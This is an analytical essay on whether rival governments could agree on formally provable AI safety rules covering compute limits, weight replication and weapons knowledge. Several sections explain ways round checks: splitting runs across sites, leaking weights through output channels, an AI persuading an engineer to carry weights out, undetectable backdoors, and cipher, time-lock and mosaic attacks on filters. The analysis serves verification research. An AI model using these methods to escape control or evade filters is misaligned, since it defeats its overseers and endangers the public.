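# Negotiating safety specifications that rival states would accept as the basis for AI proofs

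## What a safety proof proves, and what states would have to agree on first

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program or machine meets a written requirement. Chip designers have relied on it for more than two decades, and engineers have, with enormous effort, proved properties of an entire operating-system kernel. Since 2023, several AI researchers, including Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) in *Provably safe systems*, have argued that powerful AI systems should also have to come with proofs. Some have added that such proofs could support agreements between governments that distrust each other, especially the United States and China.

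A proof has to be of a particular statement, and "this system is safe" is too vague to be one. Two governments that meant to rely on each other's proofs would first have to agree on the statement to be proved. They would probably disagree at once about content norms, which are rules about what an AI system may say on political, moral or social matters. Three other kinds of rule look more promising. A compute limit caps the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train or run a system. A ban on autonomous replication would stop AI systems from setting up running copies of themselves on other computers without human authorisation. Controls on weapons knowledge would keep systems from materially helping anyone make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Each is a narrow specification, which covers one bounded property rather than safety in general. It is an open question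 whether rival governments would accept any of them, and whether the main dangers would remain if they did.

### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose coauthors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, gives the usual account of how such a proof would work. It builds a guarantee from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings and of how the system affects them. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. If the world model is wrong, the proof is still mathematically valid but may give no assurance that the system is safe in practice.

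Without a world model, a verifier can only check a system's outputs, but people mostly care about outcomes. If a machine makes DNA to order, a verifier can check a requested sequence against a banned list without a world model, but to prove that the sequence won't make people ill, it needs a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. A sound upper limit on the probability of breaching the specification also counts as a guarantee.

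"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades safety specifications from level 0 (none at all) to level 7 (one that encodes everything people might want in every context). Level 3 is a hand-written specification of a limited property that is fairly easy to express formally, and a compute limit belongs there. The paper's example of a much harder specification is that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, so the world model would have to be very detailed, and people disagree about whether borderline cases count as harm. Two governments with different ideas of harm would disagree about many more cases, which is the main reason to consider narrow specifications.

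A formal specification is a statement, in mathematical language, of what a system must or must not do. A safety property is a specification that a named bad event never happens, so any breach shows up in a finite record of behaviour. (Dalrymple and colleagues note that they use "safety" more loosely.) "This data centre never performs more than L operations" is a safety property, because a faithful log would show the operation that broke the limit. "Every accident is eventually reported" is not, because however long the log runs, the report might still come later. With a thirty-day deadline, it would be a safety property. Treaty drafters have reason to prefer safety properties in this strict sense, since a government that accuses another of cheating needs evidence of a specific breach.

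### Why a proof suits parties that distrust each other

Governments could test each other's AI systems instead, which is far easier than proving them safe, but tests reveal only the failures that testers happen to find. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that ChatGPT was evaluated for several months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Testing is even less reliable between rivals, because a developer can plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. A state that finds no failures in its rival's system has therefore learned little if the rival wanted to hide them.

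A state can check a rival's proof without trusting the rival. The prover hands over a proof certificate, a file containing a proof that a machine can check. The other side runs a proof checker, a small program that accepts or rejects the file. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be extremely hard, while the check is quick and mechanical. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a system for formal mathematics whose checker takes about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. A ministry could have its own engineers write such a checker and run it on its own computers, even if the certificate came from the rival's AI. In Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme, AI may write the code and the proof, but humans keep control of the checker.

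Dalrymple and colleagues argue that certificates would let several parties confirm, with minimal trust among them, that a system meets a specification all of them can inspect. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which states ratified in part because they could verify that nobody was turning nuclear activities to military use. The comparison overstates a little what a proof can establish, because nuclear inspectors go to the site and examine the material, whereas a checker processes a file. The checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but not that those premises describe a real building in Nevada or Guizhou. The checking side also needs the program that the certificate is about, which the other side may regard as a secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for confirming a claim without revealing the data behind it, may ease the secrecy problem,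 but they don't help establish that the premises match the real building.

### A limit on operations, worked through

Dalrymple and colleagues list, among other applications, a data centre whose software must respect legal caps on computing. A simplified version shows what the proof covers.

Let the limit L be 10²⁶ operations, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic. The program keeps a running total, c, which starts at zero. A customer who wants to run a job asks for a budget of w operations. If c + w is no more than L, the program adds w to c, starts the job, and cuts it off once it has used w operations. Otherwise it refuses. Four jobs arrive in turn (figures in units of 10²⁵ operations, so that L is 10):

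| Job | Budget requested (w) | Total before (c) | c + w | Decision | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 6 | admit | 6 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 9 | admit | 9 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 11 | refuse | 9 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 10 | admit | 10 |

Let T be the number of operations that the chips have actually performed. The claim to prove is that T ≤ c ≤ L at every moment. Computer scientists call this an invariant, meaning a claim that is true at the start and that no step of the program can make false. At the start, the claim is true because 0 ≤ 0 ≤ L. Refusing a job changes nothing. Admitting a job raises c to c + w, which the program has just checked is at most L, so c ≤ L still holds. The job can then add at most w to T, and c already includes that w, so T ≤ c holds both while the job runs and after it ends. The program has no other steps, so T never exceeds L, whatever jobs arrive and whoever sends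 them.

The order of the steps matters. If the program added w to the total only when a job finished, and two jobs of 6 × 10²⁵ operations arrived together, it would read c as zero for both and start both, and together they would use 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. A tester who sent jobs one at a time would never see this error, but nobody could produce a valid certificate for that version, because the claim is false for it. But the proof does not show that the program is useful, since a program that refuses every job satisfies the same property.

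The proof also assumes that the counter is accurate, that the list of chips is complete, and that the machines run the program the certificate covers. The checker still accepts the certificate if any of these assumptions is false. If the counter logs nine operations for every ten the chips perform, a recorded total of 10²⁶ means a real total of about 1.11 × 10²⁶. Two thousand chips in an undeclared building, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in a hundred days, roughly a sixth of the limit, and T includes none of them.

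Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a demonstration in which a hidden capacitor on a chip, charged by a rarely used instruction, eventually opened a backdoor. They still argue that because computers have finitely many states, any safety property without a proof must have some way of failing, which a sufficiently capable adversary may find. This is correct for the formal description of a machine, but a state worried about cheating also has to consider whether the physical machine matches that description.

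### Words, formula and world model

Two states that wanted to use this small program would have to agree on three things, and agreeing on one would not settle the others.

The states would need to agree on both a written rule and a formula that matches it. Suppose they sign the rule "No party shall train an AI system using more than 10²⁶ operations." The formula proved above is that T never exceeds L, where T counts operations on the listed chips of one data centre. A developer could split a single training run between two data centres, with 9 × 10²⁵ operations in each. Both certificates would be valid, but the system would have used 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, nearly twice what the rule allows. Conversely, two unrelated systems of 6 × 10²⁵ operations each would comply with the rule, but if both were trained in one data centre, the program would block the second. To fix both problems, the formula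 would have to count operations per training run and across sites. The states would then have to define a training run, including whether later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) adds to the total. Diplomats can leave a phrase like "train an AI system" vague so that everybody can sign, but they would have to define it to write the formula.

The states would also have to agree on a world model that states which chips exist, what the meters measure, and why anyone should believe either. For rivals this is likely to be the hardest part. In their data-centre example, Dalrymple and colleagues include "cryptographically secured hardware" in the world model, so the proof assumes that the hardware is secure. It also assumes a complete list of chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) shows how much work that would take.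 It describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, lets the other side verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a violation. This works only if the other side knows where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onward rather than rely on finding secret data centres, because covert sites may be hard to detect, the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and advances in distributed training will let many sites act as one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the chips themselves to verify claims such as "this model was trained with less than *X* total FLOP". This requires tamper-proof enclosures, an openly auditable design and a supply chain that every party has been able to monitor.

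Some critics think that depending on a world model makes the whole approach unworkable. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. They also offer a way to quantify the doubt. If the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a property proved over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-ten-thousand chance of failure per day, the guarantee drops to about 69 per cent over a ten-year agreement. For a compute limit, a government hiding chips is a much more immediate worry than a revision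 of physics, and rivals would estimate ε very differently, each assigning a lower value to its own data centres.

### Who has proposed it

Tegmark and Omohundro started from proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula proposed in the late 1990s. Such software comes with a proof that running it will satisfy given specifications. They called for a global industry standard under which powerful hardware would run only code that carries such a proof, and hardware providers would be legally required to enforce this. Their model was drug approval, where a company must satisfy a regulator before it may sell. They wrote that society would agree on the standards, but they did not discuss how hostile governments would do so. Dalrymple and colleagues extended the idea to agreements among distrustful parties the following year, but gave it only one paragraph.

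Scher and Thiergart include "Provably Safe AI" in a catalogue of ways states could verify each other's AI work. They rate its feasibility as medium, estimate that it would take 3 to 15 years, and describe it as technologically immature. They add that even with a proof, the other side would need confidence that the deployed model is the one that was trained. They rate the feasibility of interviews with AI staff and protection for whistleblowers as high, and estimate that these would take less than a year. These are two authors' rough estimates, but the ranking is plausible. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives proof a later role. States would begin with a compute limit, and progress on AI with provable guarantees could be one condition for raising it. He also reports that many AI developers consider provably safe systems intractable, so he sketches other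 conditions.

Advice to governments has so far been more general. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that the US government start a project to develop ways of verifying treaties, possibly in collaboration with Britain's Safeguarded AI programme. It lists hardware mechanisms, on-site inspections and remote sensing as methods. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up verification technology for agreements between "mutually distrustful parties".

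A search of news coverage found no government that had proposed an agreement based on proofs by December 2026, though it would miss an offer made in private. The nearest thing to state involvement it found was support for research, well short of a negotiating position. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funding body, commissioned the study by Petrie and colleagues, and Dalrymple gave it as his affiliation in 2024. The prominent international proposals of 2026 rely on tools other than proofs. In July Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, called for a watchdog that would test and review leading models for up to 30 days before release, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). In October four hundred scientists from 34 countries asked for a body that would set containment standards for the whole industry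 and keep a public register of serious incidents, according to *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Infostart. The scientists, who include Bengio, a co-author of the 2024 framework, want to start with isolation from outside networks and independent oversight. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technological sovereignty, holds that the EU's own AI Act can deal with the risks.

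## Compute, replication and weapons knowledge written as formal properties

Rival governments can share a specification only if they can resolve disputes about breaches without first resolving their political differences. This suggests testing a specification for political neutrality by asking whether both sides could decide if a breach occurred without judging the meaning or merit of what the AI system says. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations on a training run passes because any dispute would be about a count. A ban on output that incites hatred or harms public order fails because the two sides would have to agree on what a sentence means and whether it is objectionable.

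Computer scientists Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *LLM Censorship* between semantic and syntactic constraints on a language model. "Gives no instructions for illegal acts" is semantic, because somebody has to understand the text to apply it. "Contains no ethnic slur from this list" is syntactic, because a program can search for the listed strings without understanding the text.

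The slur list also shows that the test guarantees little. If a government supplied a list of dissidents' names, a program could block them just as mechanically and breaches would be easy to judge, but the other government would presumably refuse to sign. The test covers only how the parties judge a breach later. They still have to agree beforehand on what goes into the rule, and a number is easier to negotiate than a list of names.

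### Equal words, unequal effects

A rule with neutral wording can still favour one side. Suppose state A already runs a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, state B's best model took 10²⁵, and both sign a limit of 10²⁴ on new training. A keeps the better model and B is barred from building its equal, so B could fairly object that the limit protects A's lead.

The most detailed draft of such an agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new training above 10²⁴ operations while existing models stay in use. It lists among the costs that the plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". Both sides can be right to complain, because the leader keeps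 its advantage in finished models but can no longer use its extra chips to pull further ahead. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the fear of one-sided restraint in both the United States and China. Lobbyists told the US Congress that strict safety rules would hand the lead to China, while the Chinese government backed away from stricter proposals amid talk that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

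Defenders of a limit can reply that states can bargain over its unequal effects, and that a formula with a number in it gives them something specific to negotiate. Negotiators can move the limit or let it lapse. Finke recommends that agreements limiting AI development last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for continuing development safely. States could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances. Negotiators can also offer compensation. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, sets a "Moratorium Threshold" on computing power and commits its parties to work towards sharing the benefits of safe AI worldwide. One reader, commenting in *International treaty for global compute caps*, suspected that the benefit-sharing clause would put some countries off.

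How long the inequality lasts depends on whether the agreement also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall threefold each year. If that continued under the limit, then in a little over four years either state could match A's old 10²⁶ model with a run of 10²⁴ operations (3⁴ is 81), and A's head start would be gone. But the same trend would make the limit useless against dangerous models, so the MIRI draft bans the research that drives it, and that ban also preserves A's advantage.

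The research ban also fails the neutrality test, because someone has to judge whether a piece of work advances towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues partly avoid this with a whitelist. Inspectors would confirm that permitted training runs use only approved methods, which is closer to a syntactic check.

### The compute limit

The counter worked through earlier kept one data centre under its limit. A treaty limit has to follow the model across data centres. For each model m, let A(m) be the set of computing jobs that went into making it, and let f(j) be the number of operations in job j. The rule is:

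C(m) = the sum of f(j) over all jobs j in A(m), and C(m) ≤ L for every model m.

This is a safety property, because the sum can only grow and any breach appears at a definite entry in the log. The formula does not refer to the model's outputs. Almost all the difficulty lies in deciding which jobs belong in A(m).

Even f needs a careful definition, because chips can work with longer or shorter numbers, and operations on shorter ones take fewer resources. *Article II* of the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It*, a 2025 book on superintelligence, counts either the operations performed or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. If the conversion is proportional to the length of the numbers, a run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers is equivalent to 7.5 × 10²³ at 16 bits, so the actual figure counts. A run of 6 × 10²³ operations on 32-bit numbers is equivalent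 to 1.2 × 10²⁴, so the converted figure counts. Both runs exceed a limit of 10²⁴, so the developer gains nothing by changing the format.

If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV* sets L at 10²⁴ operations for any training run and at 10²³ for post-training (any training after a model's first large run). Governments would have to report runs of 10²² operations or more before the runs start. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the same thresholds. These are low by present standards. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10²⁴.

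The draft defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and self-play. But its limits apply to each run separately, and nothing in Articles II and IV adds successive runs together. A developer could give one model twenty rounds of post-training at 9 × 10²² operations each, a total of 1.8 × 10²⁴, without any round exceeding the limit. Inspectors would have advance notice of each round, since all of them are large enough to report, and could refuse permission. Compliance would then depend on the inspectors' discretion, which a proof cannot cover. Defining A(m) as every job in the model's history makes the limit apply to the total.

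European regulators have had to define which computation counts towards a model's total, because the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers add up the compute used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Somebody who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, would start counting fine-tuning at 15 per cent. They estimate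 that fine-tuning improves a model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it reaches 14.4 per cent of the original compute. Fine-tuning that used 20 per cent would pass their cut-off but not the Commission's. Both cut-offs are reasonable, but a formal specification would have to use one of them.

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this can save up to about ten times the compute. Suppose the teacher took 8 × 10²³ operations and the student 3 × 10²³. Each is under 10²⁴, but together they total 1.1 × 10²⁴, so whether the student exceeds 10²⁴ depends on whether A(student) includes the teacher's jobs. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that it should. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted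 budget of 6 million dollars omits the cost of a stronger model that, by their account, served as a teacher. The EU guidelines also take the original model's compute into account for distilled versions, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

Casper and colleagues would not count the compute behind openly available models that a developer gets for free, partly because records of how they were made are often poor. They would still count it for models that the same developer released shortly before, since it could otherwise publish a half-finished model and restart its count from zero. A developer that pays to query somebody else's closed model doesn't know how much compute is behind the answers, so they allow reasonable estimates. A regulator may accept an estimate, but a proof would need an agreed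 upper bound. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to counting the compute behind synthetic data, on the ground that developers rarely use everything they generate.

Casper and colleagues also want to exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, such as teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the limit doesn't discourage it. This is sensible policy, but it would make the formula depend on judgement again, since inspectors would have to decide what each job was for. Casper and colleagues admit that developers can pass off ordinary improvements as safety work, and ask for auditable justifications. The MIRI-style draft exempts only jobs on a list approved by a two-thirds vote of the treaty's executive council, which keeps the formula mechanical.

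Developers can split a training run among many small sites. The draft covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 1.584 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. A cluster of that size at full efficiency would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but a hundred of them working together would need about a week, or a little over two months at a tenth of full efficiency. The draft legally treats them as one cluster if somebody has networked them to share a workload, but a certificate for one site can't show whether anybody has done so.

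Scher and Thiergart suggest that each site could prove on its own that the data flowing in and out stays below a cap. A group of 128 chips might have fast links inside it and an outside link fast enough to send text to users but too slow to exchange the updates that joint training needs. The cap is easy to state and check, but researchers are trying to make joint training work over slow links, and if they succeed, the cap will no longer prevent it.

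A proof of C(m) ≤ L needs a log of every job on the known chips, a record of which models each job served, and grounds for believing that no chips are missing. Baker and colleagues similarly divide verification into checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones. If it isn't clear whether a job belongs in A(m), the proof can include it, because overcounting may block a compliant run but can't hide a breach.

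**Computing at the time of use.** C(m) excludes compute used after training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times more compute on each answer usually reduces the training compute needed by about a hundredfold. For mathematics and coding, using 10⁵ to 10⁶ times the usual amount per answer reduces it by a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold. A model trained within a limit of 10²⁴ operations might then perform, on some tasks, like one trained with 10²⁶. Because every answer needs the extra compute, this is an unattractive way to serve millions of customers but a tolerable one for a government with a few important questions. States could also limit operations per answer, but they would then have to monitor how people use the models. Scher and colleagues limit training partly because controls on use would require more invasive measures.

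The more basic weakness is that no theorem connects C(m) to danger. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy", as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes. If the threefold yearly trend continues, in five years a run of about 4 × 10²¹ operations would match what 10²⁴ achieves today, and the draft wouldn't require anyone to report it. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer architecture behind today's language models alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Baker and colleagues note more generally that verifying a rule, however well, doesn't establish that the rule achieves its purpose.

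### Replication

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Let W be the set of weights that an agreement covers and H the list of machines allowed to run them. The rule is:

for every w in W, every machine h and every time t, if w runs on h at time t, then h is on H.

This is a safety property because a breach is a single event at one machine. It also passes the neutrality test, since inspectors can find out where a file is running without judging its output.

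The formula covers more than autonomous replication, because a spy who copies the weights to an unlisted machine violates it even if the AI system did nothing. Most governments would probably welcome that. The formula also misses some autonomous replication, because a system that starts ten unapproved copies of itself on listed machines complies. It would help to add a second clause requiring a human to sign an approval for each copy before it starts. This is still a safety property, because a missing signature is evident when the copy starts.

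Altered copies are harder to cover. Rounding the weights to save memory, or training them for another hour, produces a different file that behaves almost identically. W therefore has to include descendants, which raises the same problem of lineage as distillation. Published weights are harder still, because anyone may download them and run them anywhere. No list of machines makes sense for them, so the rule can only protect weights that their developer keeps secret. A system that set up a published model on an outside computer and gave it instructions would break no rule, though it would gain much the same help as from a copy of itself.

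#### "Cannot", "does not" and "is prevented from"

Negotiators could also mean very different things by "an AI system must not replicate".

"The system cannot replicate" is a claim about ability. Proving it would require showing that no prompt, tool or sequence of actions leads to a running copy elsewhere. The world model would have to describe every computer the system might reach, including all its security flaws, and further training could make the claim false. Researchers do test for the ability, but failing to find it doesn't prove that the system lacks it.

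"The system does not replicate" is a claim about behaviour. Inspectors can check past behaviour by reading a log, but to prove the claim for the future they would need a theorem covering the network's behaviour on every input it might receive. Scher and colleagues describe the workings of current networks as effectively opaque to human observers, and nobody is likely to provide a certificate for behaviour they can't explain.

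"The system is prevented from replicating" is a claim about the system's surroundings, and it needs a different kind of proof. The proof must show that, whatever the network outputs, the software around it never sends the weights out and never starts a copy without a signature. Because the formula covers all possible outputs, including those of a system that is trying to escape, the prover doesn't need to know anything about the network. This is the same kind of task as the operating-system kernel proofs mentioned earlier. It is clearly the version a treaty should aim for.

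A cap on outgoing data can keep a model's weights from leaving a site without anyone reading the traffic. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and the service sends users a billion tokens (word fragments) a day. At about 4 bytes per token, that is 4 gigabytes a day. If software caps the outflow at that rate, the weights would take at least 250 days to get out, even if every byte secretly carried part of them to an accomplice outside. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut this to about two months, so an operator who replaces or re-encrypts the model every month would change it before a full copy got out. A filter that looked for weights in the traffic would do much worse, because the system could scramble them first.

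Scher and Thiergart describe an arrangement in which strong security keeps the weights inside a data centre that inspectors monitor closely. They say monitoring all running copies is difficult because someone has to know where every copy is. A proof about one site shows only that the weights did not leave by the routes included in the proof's world model. If the model omits human couriers, for example, the proof remains valid even when the network persuades an engineer to carry the weights out on a disk. The proof also doesn't cover copies that left before monitoring began.

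### Weapons knowledge

The third rule is that for every input x, the system's answer M(x) is not in K, the set of texts that would materially help someone make a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon. Unlike a list of machines, K can't be written down, because whether a text helps depends on its meaning and on the reader's knowledge and equipment. The rule fails the neutrality test, although governments would probably find its purpose the easiest to share.

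#### Why no program can judge every program

No program can read every other program and correctly say whether it will ever print a recipe for nerve gas. Suppose a program D could. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe if and only if P eventually stops, so D could be used to tell whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result to every property of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks, except properties that all programs have or none do.

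Glukhov and colleagues apply this to language models, which can write code on request, and conclude that no filter can correctly classify every possible program as malicious or not. They concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because these have finite memory. A checker could in principle go through every state of such a machine, but a single gigabyte can be in 2 to the power of about 8 billion states, far too many to check. More importantly, Rice's theorem only rules out a method that works on every program. A developer who must supply a certificate can write a program simple enough to prove things about, as with the operation counter. A weapons recipe is also usually ordinary text rather than code, so the theorem covers only part of the problem.

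#### Disguise

Glukhov and colleagues give a second argument that applies to ordinary text of limited length. A user can ask the model to answer in code, for instance by shifting each letter three places. If the plain answer is forbidden, the coded answer must also be forbidden for a user who can decode it. For any harmless text p and any forbidden text q, some code turns q into p. Without information about which codes the user has, a filter can't distinguish an innocent p from an encoded q, so it would have to block p. The same goes for every other harmless text, so the filter must either block everything or let everything through.

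The proof assumes a model that can apply any code and a filter that sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues admit that a real attacker won't know in advance which harmless text to aim for, and would use a simple cipher instead. The output would then usually look like gibberish, which a strict filter could refuse.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a disguise can also read like normal text. Its main result, which concerns filters on the user's input, uses a time-lock puzzle, a mathematical problem that is quick to set but slow to solve. The solver starts with a number r, squares it t times in a row, and keeps only the remainder on division by n at each step. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the answer is 16. Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can instead divide 2¹⁰ by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, take the remainder, 4,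 and compute 2⁴ = 16. When n is hundreds of digits long, people who don't know its factors are believed to be unable to find this shortcut, and they can't speed up the squarings by sharing them among many machines.

The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key that is the solution to a puzzle. A language model writes by choosing at random among likely next words, and the attacker uses the encrypted message in place of those random choices, so the result reads like an ordinary prompt. The target model recovers the choices from the words, takes the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that has much less time than the model can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. A filter as powerful as the model might, but Ball and colleagues point out that this raises the question of who checks the filter.

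They extend the result to output filters. For every model, there is another that runs about as fast and whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The proof uses a constructed definition of harm, in which a text is harmful if it hides a puzzle containing a harmful message. All the results rest on unproved but widely used cryptographic assumptions, and they cover only filters without access to the model's internals.

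No ordinary model would follow these steps unless somebody had built it to, and Ball and colleagues accept that their models may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography tend to become real, and cite a 2016 attack that stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed theoretical. Their concession matters less between rival states, because neither can assume that the other's model is ordinary. But a government that wanted to pass a recipe to a proxy could just send it, and would hardly need an AI system with a backdoor. So the results matter mainly for what a certificate can rest on. A proof about a fast filter in front of an arbitrary model does not establish that M(x) is never in K. Filters may still stop most people most of the time, but that has to be measured.

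#### Harmful answers from harmless parts

Even a filter that judges each answer correctly can miss harm spread across several answers. Glukhov and colleagues describe "mosaic prompts", where a user collects harmless pieces and puts them together. In their example, the user asks in three separate conversations for an email inviting someone to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes in a file, and a function that emails a file to a server. Together, the answers make a program for stealing passwords.

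Even a system that can answer only "yes" or "no" can leak a forbidden text. The user asks it to write the text privately, convert it to binary digits and report the first digit as "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0, then asks for each later digit in turn. A text of 1,000 characters takes 8,000 questions. This works only if no input filter stops the questions. The mosaic attack in general also helps only a user who knows how the parts fit together. A person who can already assemble a weapon from textbook chemistry gains little from an AI system that recites the textbook, but someone who lacks only one step may gain a great deal. A formula for the rule would have to cover everything that any group of cooperating users learns across all their conversations and accounts, and the operator doesn't know who is cooperating.

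#### Rules on data and access instead

States could avoid judging a system's answers by regulating its training data instead. Let D be everything the developer trained on and B an agreed list of dangerous documents. The rule is that no document in D is on B. D is finite, so a program can check every document, and exact matching involves no judgement of meaning. To catch paraphrases and translations, the two sides could agree on a classifier k, a fixed program that gives each document a score, and require k(d) to be below some threshold for every d in D. Both sides will get the same score from the same program even if they disagree about what a document means, so they argue about meaning once, when they choose k, rather than every time one accuses the other.

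These checks fit the verification that others have proposed for other reasons. Baker and colleagues treat "declared models, data, and code have the required properties" as one of the main claims that states would verify. Article IV of the draft treaty gives inspectors supervised access to the training data of every run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, with protections against copying, and lets them block a run if they don't get that access. A rule on data would therefore need few new inspection rights for those runs. It would not cover models trained before the agreement, and D would have to include whatever the system can look up on the internet while answering. The list B is also a hazard, since a terrorist would want a catalogue of the most useful weapons documents. The parties could exchange digital fingerprints of the documents instead, but these match only exact copies. A capable model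 might still work out a dangerous method from ordinary chemistry and biology, which is the mosaic problem again inside the model.

The other substitute restricts who may ask. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers have long controlled access to information without judging each use of it. A developer could keep two systems, one trained without the dangerous material and open to everyone, and one trained with it. The formula is that if the second system answers user u, then u is on the list of cleared users. A proof needs to show only that the software checks the user's credential before every answer, and that nothing passes from the second system to the first. Governments would still argue about who deserves clearance, though each could keep its own list. The rule fails completely once anyone publishes or steals the second system's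 weights, so it depends on the replication rule.

A more restrictive option is a closed list of approved questions and answers. Glukhov and colleagues observe that this would make the model little more than a large lookup table, and that checking every combination of entries could be impractical. Such a list might suit a machine that does one narrow job.

Ranking the three rules by ease of proof gives nearly the reverse of ranking them by relevance. The compute limit and the replication rule are the closest in ease of proof. A replication proof can be done site by site, while the compute limit needs a record of jobs across all sites. The compute limit is still easier to prove because its core is a small counter, whereas confinement has to hold across a whole software system against an AI that may be trying to escape.

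| Rule | Ease of statement | Ease of proof | Closeness to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute limit | 1st: a sum and a number, once the parties agree which jobs count | 1st: a small counter, plus complete records of chips and jobs | 3rd: training compute is a proxy that weakens as methods improve |
| Replication | 2nd: a list of machines, with difficulties over altered copies and published weights | 2nd: provable for "is prevented from", site by site; out of reach for "cannot" | 2nd: escape is a danger in itself, but the damage depends on what the copies do |
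| Weapons knowledge | 3rd: depends on what a text means and who reads it | 3rd: no general filter on answers; rules on data or access are provable | 1st: the rule names the harm; the substitutes are a step removed |

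## What tests on AI systems show about the three properties

The compute limit is the easiest of the three rules to prove, but the least directly related to the harm it is meant to prevent. Tests show that more training compute makes models more capable, but also that developers can improve models in several ways without increasing training compute.

### Training compute as a proxy

Meta released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months of 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its methods had little time to improve between releases, so the series isolates the effect of scale fairly well. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used the series to estimate how benchmark scores rise with pre-training compute, the operations spent on a model's first large training run. GPT-4.5 had ten times the pre-training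 compute of GPT-4 and did at least as well as the estimate predicts. This evidence is limited to one family of models and one comparison.

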